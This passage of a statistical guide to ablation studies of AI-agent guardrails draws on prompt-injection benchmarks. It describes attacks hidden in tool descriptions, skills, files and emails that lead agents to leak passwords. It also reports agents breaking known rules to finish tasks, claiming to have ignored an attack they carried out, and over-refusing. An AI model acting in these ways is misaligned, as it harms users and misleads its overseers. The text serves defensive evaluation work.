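| AgentDyn | 25.0% | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| MSB | 24.8% | 5.7 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| InjecAgent-Base | 14.7% | 7.2 | 7.7 | −0.1 |
| MCPTox | 5.2% | 2.2 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

C clearly gets most of the credit on PASB. It has a modest lead on MCPTox, where few attacks succeeded to begin with, and is roughly level with P on three other benchmarks. B gets the largest share on MSB, which tests attacks that arrive through an agent's external tools. When used alone, B stops every MSB attack, which neither P nor C does, so B does more than avoid refusals.

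The results do support the narrower claim that C is the best single part to have. With only C switched on, the attack success rate is zero on four of the six benchmarks, 1.7% on AgentDyn and 4.5% on MSB. With only P, the rate on PASB is 31.0%, and B alone lowers the rate very little outside MSB.

The developers acknowledge that two further sets of cases, ASB and InjecAgent-Enhanced, can't identify any part's contribution, because no attack succeeded in any arm, including the one without defenses. Every formula gives zero on these sets. Leave-one-out also gives zero on AgentDojo, but for a different reason. Anyone who reports a zero should therefore also report the attack success rate without defenses.

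C is also a bundle of four things that one switch turns on together: the permissions derived from the request, the list of effects, the checks themselves and the component that combines the verdicts of P and C. The 39.1 points on PASB are therefore the combined contribution of all four. The developers ran the experiment only once, with the model's randomness set to the minimum, and don't claim statistical significance for any difference.

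They also concede that the full combination has no demonstrated security benefit of its own, because some smaller combination does equally well on every benchmark. But that smaller combination varies by benchmark, and only the full system stops every attack in all the tests. C with B comes closest, matching the full system everywhere except on WASP, a benchmark for web agents. WASP contributes just 24 cases, so there is little evidence for also including P.

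### What an average hides

On AgentDojo, removing P causes no loss, although its Shapley value is 18 points. All of that value comes from the orders in which P is added before C, when the system has either no other part or only B. Nobody who has built PACE would deploy those combinations. An owner deciding whether to keep P should look at the arms they might actually deploy. The Shapley value is more useful for describing how the total effect is divided among the parts.

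A part's value can also change when researchers divide another part differently. For example, suppose B is left out and the four pieces of C are useless unless all of them are present. With a single switch for C, P and C each get half the credit. With a separate switch for each piece, there are five parts to put in order, and P gets the credit unless it comes last, which happens in a fifth of the possible orders. P's share rises from 50% to 80%, and the pieces of C share the remaining 20%, even though the software hasn't changed. Shapley values divide credit fairly among whichever parts the researchers choose to list.

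*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides a larger example, although it measures how well an agent answers questions, not how safe it is. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a small language model: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that require looking up several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tools had a Shapley value of 0.177 and structured reasoning had 0.028.

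The small positive value for structured reasoning is an average of positive and negative effects. Adding it to an agent with only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. Adding it to one with tools, planning and self-reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Liu cautions that none of the largest reversals passes a statistical test that allows for the number of comparisons, so the individual cases are illustrations at best. Still, a developer can't tell from the average whether structured reasoning would raise or lower their own agent's score.

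Planning had a value of −0.029, and Liu writes that adding it to any combination reduces performance on average. But planning raised the score from 0.183 to 0.210 for an agent that already had tools, memory and structured reasoning.

The high value for tools also reflects the ability to submit a final answer, as Liu acknowledges. The command for submitting was bundled with the tools, so agents in half of the 32 combinations had neither and couldn't look anything up. As with P, much of the value comes from comparisons with systems that nobody would use.

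### The cost of testing every combination

The number of arms in a factorial design doubles with each added part. Three parts require 8 arms, five require 32 and ten require 1,024. A ten-part design with as many cases as PACE's ablation would produce almost 1.2 million scored outcomes. Researchers can estimate Shapley values with fewer arms by sampling some of the possible orders of adding the parts. For ten parts, 20 random orders require at most 182 arms, but the estimates have some sampling error.

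Another option is a fractional factorial design, which runs a chosen subset of the arms. For three parts, half of the eight arms can be enough to estimate each part's main effect, which is its average effect over the combinations of the other parts. The usual choice is either the four arms with an odd number of parts (P alone, C alone, B alone, and all three together) or the four with an even number (none, P with C, P with B, and C with B). In either set, each part is on in two arms and off in the other two.

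PACE's AgentDojo results show how misleading an estimate from half the arms can be. In the odd half, the arms with B have attack success rates of 33.3% and 0%, and those without it have 0% and 0%, so B seems to raise attack success by about 16.7 points. In the even half, the arms with B have 0% and 0%, and those without it have 37.4% and 0%, so B seems to lower attack success by 18.7 points and looks exactly as good as P and C. Across all eight arms, B lowers attack success by an average of 1.0 point.

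The odd half always mixes B's own effect with the interaction between P and C, and the even half mixes the same two quantities with the opposite sign. Statisticians call such effects aliased. As *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains, a researcher who runs only a fraction of the combinations can estimate certain sums of effects but can't separate the effects within a sum. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) works through the same half design for three factors and presents it as a good way to estimate main effects if the interactions between pairs are negligible. That is a poor assumption for layered defenses, because developers often add a second layer to catch what the first might miss.

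The standard way to separate aliased effects is to run more arms. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) argues that some can be separated without extra arms, by examining one factor's effect while another is held at a particular setting. This may help with some finished experiments, but a researcher who expects two guardrails to overlap would do better to include arms that test them separately and together.

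Larger designs allow fractions that distort the main effects less. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests 8 of the 16 combinations of four aids for a coding agent. In this design, interactions between two aids don't distort the main effects, but they can't be separated from one another, and interactions among three aids still distort the main effects. The best combination, as predicted from the main effects, wasn't among the eight, so the researchers added it as an extra arm. This was a sensible precaution, because otherwise they would have recommended a system they had never run.

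Even a fraction of this kind can mislead when defenses are highly redundant. Suppose that 40% of attacks succeed against an undefended agent, and that any one of four guardrails can stop every attack. Each guardrail's main effect is 5 points when estimated from all 16 arms. It is 10 points when estimated from only the eight arms with an even number of guardrails, and zero from the eight with an odd number, because each of those arms has at least one guardrail and so no attack succeeds.

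Testing a much smaller fraction of the possible combinations can help when researchers have many candidates and expect only a few to matter. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 short additions to a prompt for solving math problems. Each prompt contains exactly three additions, which allows 455 combinations, but the experiment tests only 21. A safety team could screen proposed guardrails this way, but the results wouldn't directly show the effect of removing one from the finished system, because no tested combination contains more than three.

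For a system already in use, a team can instead test the full system, the system with no parts, and every version with one or two parts removed. With ten parts, that makes 57 arms instead of 1,024. On AgentDojo, removing P and C together would have exposed their overlap. The plan would still miss an overlap among three parts that all do the same job, since removing any two leaves the third to do it.

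## How many runs it takes to tell an effect from chance

An arm's attack success rate can vary from run to run, though the calculations so far have treated it as exact. If the same assistant faces the same 200 attacks twice, 10 may succeed the first time and 14 the second. A gap between two arms is evidence about a guardrail only if it is larger than the gaps between repeated runs of the same arm.

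### Where chance enters

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random and then builds on what it has written, so chance can change what an agent does as well as how it phrases things. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect for agents that fix reported problems in real software, running 12 configurations ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a developer who runs each version once could easily mistake a 3-point gain from luck for a real improvement.

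Many researchers try to remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, but the output still varies. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The hardware rounds as it adds, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change the pick when two tokens are nearly tied. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, cites a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Software that keeps the calculations the same for every batch made all 1,000 identical. But it slows the model by about a third, and providers of hosted models don't guarantee identical outputs.

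*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, found that temperature zero still removes most of the variation in short answers. It helps much less with agents. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the spread between runs was always at least as large at temperature zero as at the usual settings, and sometimes larger. In one example, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

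Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. One model in these experiments solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for testing language models, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Testers should run the agent at the temperature its users normally use.

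Testers can't stop a provider from updating a hosted model halfway through an experiment, but if they alternate between the arms case by case, the update affects both arms about equally.

The choice of cases also adds chance variation, because the 200 attacks stand in for all the attacks of that kind that the assistant might face, and another 200 would give a different rate. The rate varies more when many of the cases are near copies of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew repeated sets of 100 math problems. The score's standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates.

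An attack benchmark that places 20 planted instructions in ten inboxes each has the same weakness. The usual estimate of how many independent cases such a set is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. For the math problems, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, and at that value the 200 attacks would be worth only about 26. For programming tasks grouped by software project, ρ was only about 0.04, which would make them worth about 150. Testers would have to estimate the figure for their own attacks.

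The judge makes mistakes too. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked 155 attacks on an agent twice, once with a program written for each case and once with a language model that read the record of the session. The programs counted 69 successful attacks and the language model counted 66, but they disagreed on 11 cases. Such errors matter most when few attacks succeed. If a judge mislabels 5% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones, a system with a true attack success rate of 5% will score 9.5%, and half of the recorded successes will be mistakes.

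### The difference between two arms

Suppose two arms have attack success rates p₁ and p₂ on n cases each. The standard error of the difference, which is how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new cases, is

SE (unpaired) = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

The difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

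In an invented example, 10 of 200 attacks succeed against the full email assistant, and 20 of 200 succeed when its action check is off. The difference is 5 points with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the check had no effect, is about 0.06. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this result is just short of significant.

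But that calculation treats the arms as if they had faced different attacks. They faced the same ones, and the results for each case contain more information than the totals:

| | Succeeds without the check | Fails without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against the full system | 8 | 2 |
| Fails against the full system | 12 | 178 |

In 186 cases the outcome was the same in both arms, so those cases can't show which arm is safer. McNemar's test uses only the 14 disagreements. If the check made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 is

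2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013.

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 14 tosses, and the factor of 2 is there because the split could be lopsided in either direction. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, the standard error becomes

SE (paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is 1.8 points here. The interval now runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points, and the result is significant.

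Pairing helps because some attacks are strong against every version of the assistant and others are weak against all of them. Comparing versions on the same attacks cancels out these differences. Miller calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra runs, but calculating it requires the results for each case, so readers can't do this if a paper prints only totals.

The test also shows when there is too little data to settle a question. Five disagreements in one direction and none in the other give p = 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. The five-case gap that made B look harmful on PASB therefore couldn't have been significant under this test, no matter how the individual cases split between the two directions.

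McNemar's test assumes that cases are independent. If all 12 attacks that got through only without the check used the same planted sentence, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. For related cases, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the results are within each group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error.

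*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is stricter, warning that a significance test on one run of each method can't establish that the methods differ. This seems too strict if the cases run independently, because 200 cases then give 200 separate samples of the model's randomness in each arm. But the warning is right about anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a model update or an overloaded server, which testers need repeated runs to detect.

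### When no attack succeeds

If no attack succeeds, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that the usual intervals are generally too narrow in small tests. In their simulations with 100 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

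A better upper limit is the highest true rate r that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. The probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Zero successes in 200 attacks are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend as an alternative to the usual interval, runs from 0 to about 1.9% for the same result. It is a little wider because it allows for error in both directions.

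Two arms with no successful attacks may therefore still differ. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would stop all 200 attacks in about 82% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 1%, ten times as high, would do so in about 13%. Both could show a zero in the same table, and the same caution applies to the many zeros in PACE's results. These limits also hold only for attacks like the ones in the test, and a new kind of attack could succeed much more often.

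### How many cases and how many runs

The number of cases needed to detect a difference d is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Power is the probability of getting a significant result if the difference is real. For unpaired arms, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂). For paired arms, V is the share of cases where the arms disagree, minus d².

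The table assumes independent cases, one run per case and a 5% attack success rate against the full system. It also assumes, as in the invented example, that 1% of attacks succeed only against the full system.

| Attack success rate, full system and variant | Difference | Cases per arm, unpaired | Cases, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | 2 points | 2,210 | 780 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 430 | 210 |
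| 5% and 15% | 10 points | 140 | 90 |

The coin-toss version of McNemar's test needs somewhat more cases than the table shows, especially in the bottom row. The required number of cases also grows when attacks succeed more often. Detecting a 5-point difference between rates close to 50% would take almost 1,600 cases in each unpaired arm.

A nonsignificant result from a small test is therefore a poor reason to remove a guardrail. An owner should check whether the worst value in the confidence interval is acceptable.

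Testers who can't get more cases can run the same ones several times. With K runs per case, the variance (the square of the standard error) of an arm's average score is

(variance between cases + variance within cases / K) / n.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also separates variation within cases from variation between cases. Repeating runs reduces only the variation within cases, while adding new cases reduces both. In an example from Miller, the questions' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In a paired comparison with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that testers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

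Testers should average repeated runs of the same case before comparing the arms, because pooling all the runs as if they were separate cases would make the standard error too small. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) go beyond averaging and recommend fitting an explicit statistical model, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each case is.

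Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent on their 500 tasks, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in their experiments. The calculation covers only the randomness between runs, so that many runs are enough to show that one version does better on those 500 tasks. Showing that it would also do better on similar tasks requires accounting for the choice of tasks.

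### An ablation next to plain reruns

Jin and colleagues published both an ablation and plain reruns of the same test, so the two can be compared. Their benchmark hides attacks in skills, which are packages of instructions for a type of task, and in supporting files such as scripts, notes and stored memories. They ran one agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4, three times on the same 60 cases. The attacks succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times, an average of 26.3 with a standard deviation of 2.3.

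They then removed the supporting files from the attacks but kept the user's task and any malicious wording in the skill itself. Successes fell to 15. This experiment removes part of the attack instead of part of the defense, but the statistics work the same way.

The drop of 11.3 cases, or 19 percentage points, is about five times the standard deviation of the reruns. But three runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, and there is only one result without the files. A t-test that accounts for both problems gives a p-value of about 0.05.

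There is a better argument that the drop is real. If the cases run independently and 44% of the attacks succeed on average, the standard deviation between reruns can't exceed √(60 × 0.44 × 0.56), or about 3.8 cases. Even if the spread were as large as possible in both arms, the drop would still be 2.8 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. So removing the files very probably did make the attacks less successful, although the benefit was confined to certain cases:

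| What the files do in the attack | Cases | Average successes with files | Successes without files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only carry the malicious content | 25 | 7.3 | 6 |
| Make the attack more convincing | 15 | 7.7 | 8 |
| Provide something the attack depends on | 20 | 11.3 | 1 |

Nearly the whole drop comes from the last group. Jin and colleagues define it as the attacks that the skill's text alone can't reproduce, for example because they need a script to run, so a large drop there is unsurprising. In the other 40 cases, successes fell from 15 to 14. That is no evidence that the files matter there, but 40 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

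The evidence for one of their defenses is weaker. Adding written safety instructions to the same agent reduced the number of successful attacks from 25 in the first run to 18. From these totals alone, p is about 0.18. At this attack success rate, an unpaired comparison of 60 cases can reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more, and this one is 12. A paired test might give stronger evidence. If all 18 successes were among the original 25, the two runs would differ on 7 cases, all in favor of the instructions, and p would be about 0.016. With less overlap, the evidence would be weaker. The instructions may well help, but the totals don't establish that they do. Similarly, successful attacks on another agent went from 19 to 20 when it received runtime guardrails, but this doesn't show that those guardrails are useless.

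### Testing many parts at once

Suppose a developer removes ten guardrails one at a time and tests each removal at the 0.05 threshold. If none of the guardrails does anything and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The ten tests aren't independent, because each compares a variant with the same full system. If the full system has a lucky run, all ten guardrails will look useful, so it makes sense to add runs of the full system first.

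Dividing the cases into groups creates more opportunities for false alarms. In the reruns by Jin and colleagues, attacks involving data boundaries and outputs succeeded in 2 of 10 cases in the first run and 6 of 10 in each of the next two, although nothing had been changed. If a developer had removed a guardrail after the first run, the tripled success rate would have looked like strong evidence that the guardrail protected data.

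The simplest remedy is to name the main comparison, measure and test before running the experiment. The developer can still report other comparisons, but as leads to check on new cases. If the developer in the invented example named the action check in advance, its p-value of 0.013 is significant. If it was the lowest of ten p-values, the developer should use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005, so 0.013 is no longer significant. Picking the best score from many variants exaggerates that score for much the same reason.

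Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 takes about 70% more cases for the same power. For the coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 14 runs at a threshold of 0.01, compared with 9 at 0.05. Measuring an interaction involves four arms instead of two, so with unpaired arms and similar rates, it takes about twice as many cases per arm to detect an effect of the same size. A team that can run only a few hundred cases would do better to name one or two comparisons that could change its decision than to test every guardrail and every pair.

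## What to measure besides blocked attacks

If researchers measure only attack success, a safety component that stops the agent from doing anything looks like a perfect defense, because an agent that does nothing never lets an attack through. Running more test cases won't correct this.

### Blocked attacks and blocked work

The ablation in *PACE* tests path confinement (P), which usually blocks a call if untrusted data could flow through it into an unsafe action. P alone lowers attack success on AgentDojo from 37.4% to 0%, but it also lowers utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The result is worse on PASB, where an agent with only P completes none of the legitimate tasks and 31.0% of the attacks still succeed.

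The check on what the user has authorized (C) has a different drawback, which is that it makes the agent refuse more often. On MCPTox, which hides attacks in the descriptions of an agent's tools, the agent refuses 42.2% of the time with none of the safety system's parts and 99.3% of the time with C alone. Adding boundary adaptation (B), which can keep a doubtful call from ending in a refusal, lowers this to 1.6%. No attack succeeds with or without B, so the extra refusals add no security. These refusal rates may not apply elsewhere, since the same undefended model refused only 0.16% of the time on the full MCPTox benchmark.

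The table shows what happens when one part is removed from the full system, in percentage points.

| Part removed | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo, utility | PASB, attack success | MCPTox, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| C | 0 | −53.6 | +39.7 | +44.2 |
| B | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | +96.2 |

The utility and refusal columns show two benefits that don't appear in the attack success rates. C preserves most of the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, and B keeps the agent from refusing nearly everything on MCPTox. P makes almost no difference in any column. An ablation study should therefore report each part's effect on every measure instead of a single number.

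C is a security check, but it also affects utility because PACE can restore a call that P blocks if C finds the call to be authorized. Much of C's benefit therefore comes from correcting P's mistakes. A developer who installed P without C would get P's blocks without these corrections.

On the AgentDyn cases in the ablation, utility falls from 66.7% with none of the system's parts to 33.3% with all three. The developers' main claim is that PACE lowers utility by at most three points on the full benchmarks, and they acknowledge that this doesn't hold for the smaller selection.

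Merging all these columns into one score requires deciding how many completed tasks a blocked attack is worth. A bank would probably choose a very different number than the maker of a calendar app.

### Acting wrongly and failing to act

Some agents must judge whether an action is still safe even when nobody is attacking them. *WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that manages wireless networks. The agent might propose a new division of bandwidth based on a measurement that has since expired. It must then decide whether to apply the change, wait for newer data, query the source again or hand the case to a human operator.

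The test has 600 episodes, and applying the change is the right decision in 200 of them. The unsafe execution rate is the share of all 600 episodes in which the agent applies a change despite a serious obstacle, such as stale evidence or an unworkable plan. Safe recall is the share of the 200 episodes in which the agent applies a complete, workable change without any violation. An agent that never applied anything would score 0% on both measures.

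Several parts stand between a proposal and the network. The integrity monitor checks whether each value behind the proposal is current, consistent and in the right unit. The action governor uses the results to choose what to do. A repair step fixes recoverable faults and recalculates whatever depends on them. Lu and colleagues removed parts from the system with GPT-5.4-mini as the model:

| Configuration | Unsafe execution | Safe recall |
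|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.8% | 72.5% |
| No integrity monitor | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| No action governor | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| No conflict and freshness checks | 35.5% | 72.5% |
| No conversion of names and units | 15.7% | 72.5% |
| No repair | 23.0% | 24.5% |

Lu and colleagues see three kinds of failure in these results. Without the monitor, the agent misses the obstacles. Without the governor, it takes actions that the evidence doesn't support. Without repair, it loses actions that it could have made safe.

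Repair stands out in the scores because removing it is the only change that greatly reduces safe recall. But the rows for the monitor and the governor are almost identical, so the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish those two failures. The agent's own records might show which part is missing. Without the governor, the record should show that the monitor found a fault and the agent acted anyway, while without the monitor, the record shouldn't include the fault.

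Without repair, the number of safely applied changes falls from 145 to 49, and the number of unsafe ones rises from 47 to 138. Lu and colleagues also understate this result by describing it as lost progress, which leaves out the 91 additional unsafe actions. The agent's choice among the possible decisions hardly gets worse, so it seems that the agent usually still applies the change when it should, but with the faults left in.

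### Finishing the task within the rules

Completion and safety rates can both look good even if the agent often breaks a rule to finish its work. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any rules. The paper's harness, E-Ledger, is for agents that work in a company's software, for example by creating users or transferring equipment. Its approval layer is a program, rather than a person, that checks each proposed action against company policy, much like the email assistant's permission check.

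| Configuration | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-Ledger | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| No approval layer | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model can break a rule it knows in order to finish a task, and that the approval layer enforces such rules. This is plausible, but one more violation in one run is very weak evidence, since the test has only 20 tasks and each five-point difference is a single task.

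The last column can't be calculated from the other two. If 80% of runs complete the task and 90% are free of violations, the share that do both could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The actual figure is 70%, so both runs with a violation also completed their tasks. The full system's one violation was in a completed task too. This is consistent with the model breaking rules to get its work done, but three runs are too few to establish that.

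The same measure is useful for judging a whole harness. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the model, Gao and colleagues compared a plain agent with an early version of E-Ledger that hadn't yet learned anything about the company's systems. E-Ledger raised the number of runs without a violation from 15 of 20 to all 20. But completed tasks fell from 11 to 7, and tasks completed without a violation stayed at 7.

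Some of the tasks are impossible under the rules, and the agent gets credit for saying so, because an agent that correctly declines has done its job. But the evaluator checks only whether the agent declared the task impossible, not whether its explanation makes sense, so an agent that declared every task impossible would collect all of those points.

### Restraint and inability

An agent that does no harm may have recognized the danger, or it may have failed to do anything relevant. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates these cases for agents that operate smartphones. In one example, an agent trying to download a song reaches a page that demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. An agent that taps an empty part of the screen also spends no money,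 but that doesn't show it was being careful.

The test has 700 such moments from more than 130 apps. At each one, the agent chooses a single next action, which counts as safe, unsafe or neither. The table shows results for four of the eight agents on the 684 moments that a program could score. The last column is safe actions as a share of safe and unsafe actions combined.

| Agent | Unsafe | Safe | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
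|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 34.8% | 15.9% | 49.3% | 31.4% |

AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini on unsafe actions alone. It avoids harm in 90.5% of cases, but it chooses the safe action in only 19.0%. A version of AutoGLM that was better at finding the right button might well cause more harm.

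Tang and colleagues also ran what amounts to an ablation of the agent's visual input. When they removed the screenshots on 200 cases, unsafe actions fell from an average of 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share of actions that were neither safe nor unsafe rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Most of the apparent safety therefore came from not acting, which a measure of unsafe actions alone would miss. Among actions that were either safe or unsafe, the safe share calculated from these averages rose only from about 80% with screenshots to 82% without them. This comparison is rough, because the cases in which an agent can still act without seeing the screen may be easier.

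The "neither" category can overstate inability, because the scoring compares each action with one safe and one unsafe reference, and a sensible response may match neither. In 98 of the 2,390 "neither" outputs, the agent asked the user for help when the reference answer was a more specific action. Counting all 98 as safe raises no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 points, but this correction may miss other reasonable responses.

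When Tang and colleagues told the agents that they could act directly if the user's instruction already authorized the action, the "neither" rate rose for four of the five models, including Gemini, where it went from 30.0% to 46.5%. Researchers who ablate a written safety instruction should therefore check whether the agent still acts at all before attributing a change in unsafe actions to the instruction.

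In a longer task, an agent can also avoid an attack by never reaching it. The email assistant might crash before opening the message with the planted line. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of malicious add-on skills for agents, puts runs in which the agent stopped early or never reached the attack in a separate category. Its judge counts an attack as blocked only if the agent or the software around it reached the attack and then explicitly refused, warned, cleaned the input or prevented the action. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with tools, similarly labels a run "indeterminate" if a technical failure prevents a clear decision.

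Removing a part may make the agent crash more often, and the crashes can hide a loss of safety. Suppose 20 of 200 attacks succeed against the full agent, with no crashes, and 15 of 200 succeed after a part is removed, with 100 crashes. The attack success rate falls from 10% to 7.5% if the crashes count as failed attacks, but it rises to 15% among the runs that finished. It is best to report both figures, because leaving out the crashed runs can also mislead if certain attacks cause the crashes.

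### Counting the error a part should prevent

If removing a part lowers a system's score, the part was useful, but perhaps not for the reason its makers give. The email assistant's action check might recognize malicious requests. Or it might take so long that the assistant runs out of time before it reaches the planted line. Researchers can investigate this by counting how often the error that the part is meant to prevent occurs with and without the part.

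In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed three parts, one at a time, from an agent that performs simulated science experiments. For each part, they counted how many of 241 tasks contained the error matching the removed part. Their study tests capability rather than safety, but the method works for both.

| Part removed | Error it should prevent | Full system | Without the part |
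|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with stored knowledge | Wrong fact or answer | 4 | 28 |
| Action check | Committing to an object in a way the check's rules forbid | 0 | 30 |
| Memory of the current task | Repeating an observation three or more times although the result is already known | 14 | 48 |

The average score also fell by 14 to 20 points with each removal. Wang and colleagues defined the errors before running the ablation, so they couldn't pick whichever error happened to increase. Each variant ran only once, and the full system's results came from a separate batch, but such large increases are unlikely to be luck.

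The evidence for the action check is partly circular. An error is defined as any action the check would block, so the count with the check on must be zero. A check that blocked good actions would also get a zero, and its count would also rise after its removal. The task scores give independent evidence that the check prevents some disasters. Without the check, 16 tasks newly ended in the worst possible score, and in 12 of them the agent got that score on the action the check would have blocked. Researchers testing the email assistant should similarly count how many password emails reach the attacker, because a count of the calls the action check would have blocked proves little.

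The explanation is less complete for the memory. When Wang and colleagues removed the cards or the action check, every new disaster occurred in a task that contained the matching error. When they removed the memory, some new disasters occurred in tasks without the matching error, so the memory probably also helps in other ways.

They also give a formula for how much of a change in score goes through the target error. If p is the share of runs with the error, then

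change in score = (change in p) × (average score with the error − average score without it) + everything else.

The two average scores come from the system before the change. Suppose an agent makes a certain error in 30% of its runs, and completes 20% of those runs and 80% of the others. Its overall completion rate is 62%. If a new part cuts the error to 10% of runs, the formula predicts a gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12 points. If the completion rate actually rises by only 5 points, "everything else" is −7. The part may be blocking useful actions too, or the agent may be making a different mistake later. Somebody still has to read the records to find out which.

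Wang and colleagues found this kind of side effect while improving an agent for simulated household tasks. After they added new checks to the harness, the agent completed 98 of 120 training tasks, up from 85, but it failed 17 tasks that the starting version had completed. In 16 of these, the first mistake was an action that the harness should have stopped, such as picking up a second object before putting down the first.

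They added checks for these mistakes and recorded what the agent did after each block. The check for objects that weren't visible blocked 186 actions, and in 168 cases the agent's next action was to move or search. The check for full hands blocked 59 actions, and the agent put the object down after 35 of them. These records matter because a block is much more useful if the agent then does something sensible, as when an email assistant that can't forward the passwords still sends the invoice.

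### What the judge looks at

All these measures depend on what the judge accepts as evidence. An assistant can forward the password emails and then write that it ignored a suspicious message. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agent harnesses, has its judge give more weight to tool calls and observed changes than to unsupported claims in the agent's final answer. It also scores utility and attack success separately, so if an assistant sends both the invoice and the passwords, the judge marks both the task and the attack as successful.

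The choice of evidence can shift the results as much as a guardrail does. In *RedAgentBench* (2026), attack success rates were 7.7 to 11.7 points higher when judged by the state of the environment than by the transcript. Comparisons between arms would still be fairly reliable if transcripts hid the same share of attacks in every arm, but a guardrail can change that share by changing the transcript. If it prints a warning after the agent has sent an email for the attacker, a judge who reads only the transcript may count the attack as stopped. The variant without the guardrail prints no warning, so the guardrail would then seem to protect the user when it only adds text.

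Researchers must also decide how to count an attack that the agent attempts but the harness stops. In *HARDE* (2026), a study of how to improve harnesses, the judge marks such a run as unsafe. In an ablation, it is useful to record both attempts and successes. If someone switches off the email assistant's permission check, the attack success rate should rise while the share of runs with an attempt stays about the same. If attempts rise too, the check was probably also influencing the model, perhaps because its error messages made the model more cautious.

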